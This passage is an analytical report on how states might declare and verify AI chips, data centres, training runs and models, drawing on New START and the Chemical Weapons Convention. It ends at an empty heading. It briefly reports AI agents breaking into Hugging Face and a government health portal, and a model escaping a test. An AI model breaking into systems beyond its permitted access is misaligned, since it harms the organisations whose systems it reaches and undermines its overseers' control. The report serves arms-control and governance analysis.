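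Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for artificial intelligence were good, but the declaration does not mention AI.

The next day Ryabkov called the declaration a possible starting point but saw no reason to expect negotiations soon. He also wanted any dialogue to cover everything that affected strategic stability, including new military technologies. That broader agenda would make an early agreement on nuclear data less likely.

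Around the beginning of December, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that American and Russian officials were discussing a future "security architecture" at working level. He thought the talks should be held "in absolute silence", according to UA.News' *Russia and the United States are continuing negotiations*. He was referring to the security order after the war in Ukraine, and he announced nothing about nuclear limits or a new exchange of data.

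The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China could begin by agreeing to announce missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two. China has rejected calls for new ones, but it voluntarily gave the United States and other countries advance notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

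## How do AI programmes differ from missiles as things to declare?

A government that announces a missile launch or lists its silos knows what it is counting. Negotiators of an AI agreement would first have to choose what to count. They could count anything from computer chips, which inspectors can see and touch, to AI models, which are files that anyone with access can copy.

Companies and governments develop advanced AI models in data centres, large buildings full of computers. Specialised processors called AI chips do most of the computing. In a training run, thousands of these chips spend weeks or months running code that adjusts a model's internal numbers, or weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

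Two papers examine how rival states could check each other's AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is written with a deal between the United States and China in mind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and had not been formally peer reviewed. Both papers rely heavily on equipment that nobody has yet tested against a determined government, so their conclusions about what would work are informed judgements.

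An AI declaration might include the following:

| Item | How a state could count it | How sensitive it is | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Number of each type, with serial numbers | Moderate | Count them at the site, or have the chips report their location |
| Data centres | Number, location and power supply | Low for well-known commercial sites, high for secret ones | Satellite images, visits and power meters |
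| Large training runs | Runs above an agreed amount of computing | High | Compare the declared work with what the chips could have done |
| Models | Models above an agreed size or test score | Very high for the weights | Run agreed tests on the model |
| Code and data | No natural unit; a state could list the versions used in each run | Very high | Repeat part of the training run in a place both sides trust |

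The sensitivity ratings are rough and partly follow Baker and colleagues, who treat models, data and code as the information that most needs protection from theft. This implies that how much computing power a country owns is less sensitive than how it uses it. A rival who learns that a country has a million AI chips knows roughly how much computing it can do, but one who learns what those chips are running may find out what the country is developing and how.

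Even a count of chips would reveal sensitive information. Washington restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy, so a complete Chinese list would show American officials how well the restrictions were working. If any chips had reached China illegally, Beijing would have a good reason to leave them off the list.

### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues separate checking what a state has declared from looking for what it has not. They divide the work into four questions:

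- Did the declared work really produce the models and outputs that the state says it did?
- Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the state claims, such as a certain score on a test?
- Does the declared work account for everything that known data centres did?
- Are there hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that the state could use for a violation?

New START had a similar division between inspecting declared bases and searching for secret ones by satellite.

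Checking what a known data centre is used for has no close nuclear equivalent, because a missile in a declared silo has only one use. Chips in a declared data centre can run a chatbot during the day and train a banned model overnight, so inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss the violation.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to answer these questions. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Each could in principle verify compliance without the rest, so a state that defeated one would still risk being caught by another.

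States could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Chips and data centres

Chips are the closest equivalent to missiles in AI. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips, and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

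Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a site declared 100,000 chips and 1 percent of them were missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Chip inspectors could take far larger samples than New START's inspectors, who usually counted the warheads on only one missile per visit. But checking declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones elsewhere.

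Servers in known places could also locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. If the reply came back in 10 milliseconds, the signal could have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip would be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers could narrow down the chip's location further.

The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. An advantage is that the owner might have to reveal only the chip's general location, much as START I rounded most coordinates to the nearest minute.

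Data centres are larger than missiles, but Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centres, which they expect to be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Few companies can make advanced chips, so monitors could follow the chips from the factory, as American monitors once did with missiles at Votkinsk. Monitors would also need a reliable count of the chips already sold, and access to any new factories that China builds.

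Inspectors can check a declared number of chips against the data centre's power supply. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs 1.5 kilowatts. A site with 150 megawatts could then run at most 100,000 chips. An owner who declared 40,000 might have to explain the difference, though the reason could be innocent, such as plans to expand.

Customers in one country may also use chips in another. Chinese organisations can rent computing power from data centres overseas, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict this, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement would have to settle whether the owner's country, the host country or the customer's country should declare such chips. START I's negotiators faced an easier version of this problem with the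 American submarines in Scotland.

### Training runs

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate the most work those chips could have done, measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could keep a register of its work and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 40 million chip-hours, and a data centre has 50,000 chips. Over six months, it has about 218 million chip-hours available (50,000 × 24 × 182). If inspectors can confirm how the owner used 190 million of them, the remaining 28 million are too few for a banned run. If they can confirm only 170 million, the remaining 48 million are enough for one.

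If the country has two such sites, each with 28 million unexplained chip-hours, the owner could have split a banned run between them, using up to 56 million in total. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across the whole country, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres too.

Confirming the declared work is the hard part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of it and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak code or data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that a cheating state might design code and data to defeat the test.

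Another approach would make large training runs impractical. Engineers could put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little outside traffic, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site but would not have to see any code.

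### Models, data and code

A state could declare that a model exists without handing over its weights. The rival would then want to know more about it, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. New START's inspectors could count re-entry vehicles under covers that hid their design. An AI equivalent would let a rival run an agreed test and see the score, but not the weights.

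The rival would also need to know that it was testing the right model, since a state could present a weaker one and use a stronger one elsewhere. Some chips can already create a protected area that runs only approved code, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using this to confirm that the tested model is the one the state trained or uses. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government. They also say the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, so even a genuine score might not show whether a model is dangerous.

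Code and data are the hardest to declare usefully. A rival would learn little from the number of files, and the contents may be what a company most wants to protect.

### Which conditions from the nuclear exchange are missing?

Several conditions helped Washington and Moscow exchange nuclear data. AI meets some of them only in part:

| Condition | New START | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that inspectors can count | Several hundred missiles and bombers on each side | Yes for chips; no for code and data |
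| A limit that the totals refer to | 700, 1,550 and 800 | None agreed |
| Independent means of checking | Satellites could see silos but not warheads | Satellites can see large buildings but not the work inside |
| Rough parity | Equal limits and fairly similar totals | The United States leads, but by how much is disputed |
| Details that do little harm in a rival's hands | Base figures did not help the other side build missiles | True of chip totals; untrue of weights, code and data |

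The lack of a limit on AI is a serious gap. Russia would have admitted a violation if it had declared 1,560 deployed warheads in 2020, but the owner of 2 million AI chips could declare them without breaking any rule or having anything to justify. Choosing a limit is also difficult. Baker and colleagues warn that even if a state could prove it had kept a training run below a certain size, someone would still have to show that this made the world safer.

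States can exchange information without agreeing to any limits, as the United States and Russia do when they announce missile launches. Exchanging chip counts could likewise help military planners who would otherwise assume the worst. But if there were no limit to check, each government would have less reason to accept inspections.

Parity matters because a weaker country may not want to reveal how far behind it is. China has already cited its smaller arsenal in refusing nuclear talks. On AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

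A lead can also make the stronger side more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Parity may therefore matter more for exchanging detailed numbers than for starting talks.

The largest difference between AI programmes and missiles is how much harm disclosing details could do. Knowing how many Minuteman missiles were at an American base brought Russia no closer to building one, but a rival that received a model's weights would have the model itself. The parties to an AI agreement could exchange detailed figures, as the nuclear parties did, but only on chips, data centres and perhaps the size of training runs.

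### Can a state declare something it can copy?

A missile can be in only one place, so New START's inspectors could spot a possible violation if they found the same identifier on two missiles. A state could declare one copy of an AI model, promise to delete it, and keep another on a hard drive, and no search could prove that every copy was gone.

Advocates of counting chips can answer that a hidden copy does little until someone runs it, and running it for many users takes many chips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest guarding the weights so closely that they never leave the data centre, and monitoring the building. Both answers work best if protection starts before anyone has copied the model, and both are much weaker if a few chips are enough for the dangerous task.

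### Would a list of sites help a thief or saboteur?

A list of data centres could show an enemy where to strike or spy. The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring, because each side gave the other the coordinates of its silos, but the United States could rely on submarines at sea to survive an attack. Data centres cannot be hidden like submarines. Russia also refused inspections after Ukraine attacked its bases, which shows how quickly a government may stop admitting inspectors in wartime.

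The list would probably add little to what a rival could learn about large commercial sites from satellite images, planning records and company announcements, but it could add a great deal about secret sites. States could reduce the risk by giving only approximate locations and leaving out which building held the most advanced model, how guards protected it, and how its computers connected to the outside. But a state that accepted full inspections would have to give exact locations, because inspectors could not visit the sites without them.

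### Do chip counts measure the wrong thing?

Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. If their methods became twice as efficient, a run of 40 million chip-hours would produce a model that previously needed 80 million. A fixed limit on chip-hours would then allow more capable models. Scher and Thiergart list this progress as one of the main difficulties for verification.

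Chip counts set a ceiling on the amount of computing, much as START I's attribution rule did for warheads. That rule assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and it was useful despite its inaccuracy. Negotiators could likewise assign each type of chip a fixed value based on its maximum speed.

The comparison is limited because a missile type generally kept its attributed number of warheads, while better code can make an old chip more useful without any visible change. A joint commission could lower the limit from time to time, but each side would probably keep its best methods secret, so neither would know how far to lower it. Tests of finished models could partly make up for this.

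### What about classified work on ordinary chips?

Russia kept its missiles at missile bases, but a military or intelligence agency can run AI on the same chips that companies use for office software, perhaps in the same building. Inspectors who asked what every chip was doing would eventually ask about secret work.

A state could include these chips in its national total without identifying them. A rival would then learn the size of the state's whole computing stock, but not how much of it served the military or how the state was using these chips.

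A limited exemption might help with that. Each state could be allowed to keep 9,000 chips closed to inspection if it had no other unexplained computing. In six months, those chips could do about 39 million chip-hours of work, just under the 40 million limit on a single run in the hypothetical ban. But in a year they could do about 79 million, so the exemption would have to be smaller if a banned run could last longer than six months. Any such exemption would be too small for a state that wanted to use hundreds of thousands of chips for secret work.

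### A six-monthly report in a fast-moving field

Declarations about AI could also go out of date faster. Under New START, the data on forces in a six-monthly update could be about seven months old by the time the next update arrived. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from February 2024 to June 2026 a lead on its capabilities index lasted a median of about seven weeks. Seven months is long enough for four leads of that length.

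This is a strong reason not to rely on six-monthly lists of the best models, but it matters less for chips and buildings, which take time to make, deliver and install. Also, if the lead passed from one American company to another, the balance between the United States and China would not change.

Like New START, an AI agreement could use notifications between updates to report events such as the start of a large training run or the opening of a new data centre.

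### Where US–China diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun talking about AI but have not announced any agreement to declare chips, data centres or models. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state groups.

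The first dialogue took place that September during trade talks in the United States, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a separate channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round by November.

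In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it "AI". A treaty on AI holdings would need to define what it covers far more precisely than either term does.

The Greek technology outlet InfoCom noted in September that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. His example was an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breaking into websites in the other country. Agents built with OpenAI's models had recently broken into the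 AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that one had breached a government health data portal.

An incident channel would resemble the missile launch notices more than New START's database. A government whose AI system had accidentally broken into a foreign network would want to explain this before the other side treated it as an attack. Because the channel would help the sender too, it might survive a breakdown in relations, as the launch notices did. Triolo thought its survival would also depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

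Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could eventually help them agree on tests for a declaration. But Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military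 AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Monitoring human involvement would be harder than counting chips, because it depends on how officers make decisions. A rival could not confirm that from satellite images or a list of equipment.

The competition over chips continued throughout these talks. China objected to the American restrictions on remote access of 16 November, three days before the presidents met. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

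The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for the 27th, apparently of November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi were also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

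## Can a state declare a company's trade secrets to a rival government?

Nuclear negotiators mostly avoided the problem of disclosing companies' trade secrets. The US Air Force owns its Minuteman missiles, for example, so Washington could decide for itself what to tell Moscow about them. Washington and Beijing would face this problem if they ever discussed AI declarations, because most advanced AI chips and models belong to companies, and some of those companies' main competitors are in the country that would receive the declaration.

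Some of the information would be trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company's method of training a model and its plans for buying chips may both qualify. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no expiry date, but it gives no protection against a competitor who works out the same thing independently. Protection ends once the secret becomes generally known. An owner can also lose protection by giving the secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential.

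A declaration without safeguards could destroy a trade secret. The company's own government might have to release the secret under a freedom of information law, or the rival government might pass it to its own companies. A company that had disclosed the secret under a legal order could still argue in court that it had taken reasonable steps to protect it, but even if it won, its competitors would know the secret.

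Scher and Thiergart assume that by the time governments need such agreements, they will play a major role in AI development. States might then own more of the secrets themselves, and the problem would shrink.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects companies

The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Many chemicals that could be used in weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so member states must declare some of what private plants make and let inspectors visit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives the declarations and sends the inspectors. The United States, Russia and China are members.

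OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the treaty's secrecy rules. The organisation may publish general information about how the treaty is working, but it needs the express consent of the state concerned to publish anything else. A company therefore has no veto of its own under the treaty.

The confidentiality policy in OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels:

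| Level | Harm if it leaked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | General reports on inspections, routine correspondence |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection reports |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Process diagrams, site photographs, lists of customers and what each one bought |

Each state chooses which of the three classification levels applies to the information it supplies, including its industry declarations. Even unclassified information stays unpublished until the OPCW clears it for release.

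Staff at the OPCW see confidential information only if their jobs require it. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the treaty's ban on disclosure continues after that. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory. Staff store information, as far as they can, in a form that does not identify the plant.

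The most sensitive details often do not reach The Hague. A plant can show inspectors its process diagrams during a visit and keep the documents on site. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and they must not record unrelated secrets they come across by accident. Similarly, a data centre could let inspectors read its register of work on a screen without letting them copy it.

But the annex requires the OPCW to give each member's initial and annual declarations to the other members routinely, however highly they are classified. Chinese officials can therefore see what the United States has declared about American chemical plants. Members must protect the information they receive about as well as they protect comparable secrets of their own, and explain on request how they do so.

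### What American companies can do about a leak

Congress added further protections in the 1998 law that implemented the treaty. The law bars the government from releasing a company's confidential information in response to a freedom of information request. An official or OPCW staff member who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to five years.

The government can still publish the information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, but it can publish even after an objection. The law does not require this notice when the government sends a company's information to the OPCW or other member states as the treaty requires.

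The chair or the senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can also get the information by asking for it in writing. The Senate did not secure a similar right to New START's database.

If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation, as it could if the government had taken its land. The U.S. Code bars the government from claiming immunity. The company must first present enough evidence that an inspector or another OPCW official disclosed or took its information without permission, and the government must then disprove the claim. The court considers, among other things, whether the same technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The company must give notice of its claim a year before filing it, and the government spends that year seeking redress through diplomacy and other means.

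The law also imposes American sanctions for at least ten years on any inspector whose leak costs the US government money, and on any foreign company that knowingly helped. A country that encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, although the president can waive these for national security reasons. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, but it must discipline those responsible. In serious cases, its director-general can waive their immunity from prosecution.

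AI companies would find some of these remedies hard to use. A year is a long time to wait in a field where the lead can change within weeks. A competitor's use of a similar training method would also be weak evidence of a leak, because the competitor could have developed it independently.

### Has the OPCW kept its secrets?

The OPCW's best-known confidentiality breach concerned its inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and did not involve industry. In February 2020 the organisation announced that an investigation had found two former inspectors in breach of their confidentiality obligations.

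Outsiders have also tried to hack the OPCW's network. In October 2018, the Dutch government said it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers attempting this in April from a car parked nearby.

Neither case is known to have exposed a company's trade secrets. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company may never learn that its secret has leaked, or may choose not to disclose it.

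### Why a rival government is a riskier recipient

New START had no secretariat, and each government sent its data directly to the other. An AI agreement that copied this would send company secrets to a government that might fund the company's competitors. The officials who read those secrets would not have signed secrecy agreements with an international body, and the company could not count on that country's courts to punish a leak.

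The American remedies would also fit this case badly, because Congress designed them mainly for leaks by OPCW staff and inspectors. If a Chinese ministry lawfully received an American declaration and quietly passed it to a Chinese company, the American company would struggle to show what the statute requires, because no inspector would have leaked anything. An AI law would also have to cover misuse by the receiving government.

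Each government would hold trade secrets belonging to the other's companies, so fear of retaliation might deter both from leaking them. But a government that discovered a leak could only withhold its next declaration, not take back the ones it had already sent.

### What AI companies already tell Brussels

AI companies already give confidential information to a foreign authority. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to publish a summary of their training data. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code.

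The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

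Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the companies or their countries at first. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, said the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

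Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. A complete answer would help a thief. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor their models after release. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine. Fines for breaking the act's rules can reach 3 percent of annual turnover.

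By November all the companies had replied, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). But the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, because it still did not fully understand how their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. She said that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press. A government that based its declarations on companies' reports could have the same trouble, and might unknowingly give a rival false information.

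Public disclosure has gone less well. Many developers had published only thin summaries of their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv.

The European case shows that American and Chinese companies will answer a foreign regulator that controls access to a large market. It is weaker evidence that they would accept disclosure to a rival government, because the companies answer the European Union themselves and it is not a military rival of the United States.

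The act may also miss some of the models a rival would most want to know about. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some experts doubt it covers the break-ins, which happened during tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official disagrees, at least where a model escapes from a test and affects the European market.

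### Would totals across companies be enough?

A government could collect figures from each company in confidence and tell its rival only the national total. If that total was 2 million AI chips, the rival would not learn from it who owned them.

But a national total can reveal a company's holdings when only a few companies contribute to it. Suppose three companies own all 2 million chips in a country, and everyone knows that the second has 700,000. If the first has a million, it can subtract both numbers from the total and find that the third has 300,000. Outsiders used the same kind of subtraction to work out how many warheads American submarines carried. A jump in the total can also reveal roughly how many chips a company added, if it was the only one to open a large data centre in that period.

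Inspectors also cannot check a national total without the figures for each site, which New START's inspectors had. A national total alone would suit two governments that only wanted to keep each other informed, but it would be a poor basis for enforcing a limit.

### Consent or compulsion?

A government could declare individual sites only with the companies' agreement or under a law. It could make disclosure a term of its contracts for AI services, or of licences to export chips. A company that had agreed would have less reason to demand compensation later.

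But voluntary consent would leave gaps. If a company with a tenth of the country's 2 million chips refused, the declaration would omit 200,000 chips. Those chips could do about 870 million chip-hours of work in six months (200,000 × 24 × 182), nearly 22 times the hypothetical limit of 40 million for a single training run. The owner of a data centre also cannot consent on behalf of customers who rent its chips, although the owner's records may show what those customers were running.

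If a company cannot do without a licence, attaching a condition to it comes close to compulsion. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress barred the government from requiring anyone to give up a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the treaty, in return for a contract or other benefit. Under a similar AI law, an export licence could still require a company to report its chips, but probably could not require it to give up a constitutional claim to compensation.

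A declaration would be more complete if the law compelled companies to report. The American chemical law makes it illegal to wilfully refuse to keep the required records, submit reports or give access to records. It also limits the burden on companies. For example, they do not have to report mixtures containing less than 10 percent of a chemical on the second of the treaty's three lists. An AI law could similarly exempt small data centres, but the threshold would have to be low, since Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with around 5,000 chips could be used together for a large training run.

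Compensation works best when a court can measure the loss. If a competitor used a leaked declaration to outbid a company for a building site, the court could estimate the cost. If the leak revealed a training method that let a rival catch up, compensation would not restore the lead that the company and the United States had lost. A law that compels disclosure should therefore exempt training methods and model weights, whatever compensation it offers.

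### Could a neutral body hold the data?

A body like the OPCW could receive the figures for each company, inspect the sites and tell each government only whether the other's total was correct. This would protect companies better than the chemical treaty, under which the OPCW passes declarations on to other members. It would also allow site-by-site checks, which national totals alone do not.

This arrangement would concentrate the risk in one organisation. Its files would be an obvious target for spies, and both governments would have to trust its inspectors. If it had the OPCW's exemption from liability, companies would need a national law like the American one to get compensation for a leak.

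Technology might reduce how much inspectors need to see. Baker and colleagues would prefer states to make declarations through systems that protect confidential information. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the work the chip's owner declared. If someone tampered with the device, its enclosure could destroy the chip. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

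They suggest that until such devices are ready, more physical access can often substitute for them. Companies would not welcome this, since human inspectors would see the most during the early years of an agreement.

### What companies could object to

Even a count of chips at each site could help competitors, because it would show how fast a company was expanding and where. A neutral body could reduce the harm by receiving the figures at once and passing them on only after a delay. START I similarly delayed publication for three months, although the other government already had the data by then.

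Companies could also complain that they would bear the risk while everyone shared the benefit. Baker and colleagues offer a partial answer. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If inspectors could verify how buyers used the chips, it might allow more sales. This would help chipmakers most, while much of the risk would fall on the developers whose models ran on the chips. But developers might value assurance that foreign competitors were following the same safety rules, since they could then test their models for longer without falling behind.

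Some companies may worry as much about their own government as about the rival's. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper restraints could concentrate information and power. The American chemical law lets officials share a company's information with other federal agencies to enforce "any other law", so a report made for the treaty could become evidence in an unrelated case. An AI law could avoid this by allowing agencies to use the information only to enforce the agreement.

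## How could AI declarations be split between a confidential and a public tier?

An AI agreement could limit who sees each part of a declaration, as well as what officials can do with it. New START is an awkward model because it gave Russian officials figures for American bases that American senators had no right to receive.

An AI agreement could use four tiers, from the widest audience to the narrowest:

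- Public: anyone can read the information.
- Treaty partner: the rival government and its inspectors can read it, and so can cleared legislators in both countries.
- Legislators: cleared legislators in the owner's country can read it, but the rival cannot.
- Closed until challenged: the owner's executive keeps it sealed unless the partner has grounds to demand an inspection.

Legislators could then read everything the rival could read, and some things it could not.

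### Which information belongs in which tier?

The split below assumes that the agreement limits large training runs. Two governments that only wanted to keep each other informed could leave training runs and models out of their declarations.

| Information | Tier | What the owner would declare |
|---|---|---|
| Chip totals | Public | A range for the whole country, including classified chips |
| Site locations | Treaty partner | Each large commercial data centre, with the number and type of its chips |
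| Training runs | Treaty partner | The place, dates and chip-hours of each run above an agreed size |
| Model details | Legislators | Full results of safety tests; the partner learns only whether the model passed |
| Classified facilities | Closed until challenged | A sealed entry for each site |

Chip totals are the best figures to publish, because they are less sensitive than details of what the chips are running, and other governments would find them more useful than anything else in the table. The total should measure computing power, because a count of chips can miss large changes. If a country replaced 500,000 of its 2 million chips with new ones four times as fast, its computing power would rise by 75 percent while the count stayed the same.

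The partner needs exact locations for its inspections, but the public could already find many of the largest sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the American research organisation MIRI, measures sites in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. An official list would therefore reveal most about the smaller sites, which may also have weaker security.

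The case for secrecy is weaker for large commercial sites. Under START I, the public could see how many missiles were at each base but not the coordinates. Governments could similarly publish the amount of computing power in each state or province.

The partner needs the chip-hours of each training run to check that a data centre's declared work accounts for its chips. If each run were announced publicly, every competitor would learn when a company was training a new model and roughly how much it was spending. Even if the declaration were confidential, competitors in the partner's country might learn this from their government. That risk is a good reason to declare only the size, place and dates of a run, and to keep its code and data at the site.

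Legislators need to know what the safety tests found to judge whether the rules make their country safer. A rival needs less detail. If a test measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the rival could learn that the model had passed without learning which questions it had answered. Weights and training methods do not belong in any tier, because neither legislators nor inspectors need copies of them.

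Military and intelligence agencies would probably refuse to list their sites openly. But if the agreement let them leave these sites out, a cheater's hidden data centre would look the same as a legitimate secret one. Sealed entries would make it possible to tell them apart. If American satellites spotted a suspicious building in China, Chinese officials could prove that it was on their sealed list and arrange a limited inspection. If they could not, inspectors would have grounds to demand much fuller access. The agreement would also need to cap the number of chips in this closed tier, or a government could put anything awkward there.

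### Four rules for releasing information

Negotiators also have to decide who publishes the public part, and when. The nuclear and chemical treaties offer four models:

| Release rule | Precedent | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | New START's joint release | A few national figures | Readers cannot tell what caused a change |
| Release after a delay | START I | Much more detail, some months late | Some details stay sensitive for years |
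| Each side free to publish its own data | New START, for most data on a government's own forces | Whatever each government chooses | A secretive government may publish nothing |
| Release by an international body | The OPCW | Reports from a neutral source | The body may need each state's consent |

Totals are the easiest to agree on because they reveal the least. AI totals would probably be even harder to interpret than missile totals. Analysts could sometimes match a change in Russia's totals to a submarine entering overhaul. But a rise in a country's computing power could come from a new chatbot service, a university or a weapons laboratory, and readers couldn't tell which from the total.

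Delaying publication works well for information about events, such as training runs, but poorly for locations. START I's three-month delay would be too short for training runs if a company took longer than that to release the finished model. After a year, knowing the size of a run would be of little use to most competitors. But a data centre stays in the same place for years, so a saboteur could use a year-old list of locations almost as well as a new one.

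A rule letting each side publish its own data without the other's consent is worth including in an AI agreement. Without it, a general promise of confidentiality might stop a government from publishing its own figures, as New START's Article VII seems to have done for the coordinates of American silos. The United States published its own data under New START and Russia never matched it, so the rule would not produce comparable figures for both sides.

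An international body could publish figures for every member in the same format. It could also keep publishing if one member stopped cooperating, although it would soon run out of new data on that member. The OPCW, however, can publish little without a state's consent. Scher and colleagues cite a more encouraging example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, but the agency still publishes regular, detailed reports.

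An agreement could combine these rules by requiring governments to publish totals twice a year, releasing the sizes of training runs after a year, and letting each government publish more about itself. Requiring publication would be new, since START I and New START only allowed the two governments to publish. If an AI agreement set a date for publication, the public could see when a government broke the rule by withholding its totals.

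### How a total can expose a secret programme

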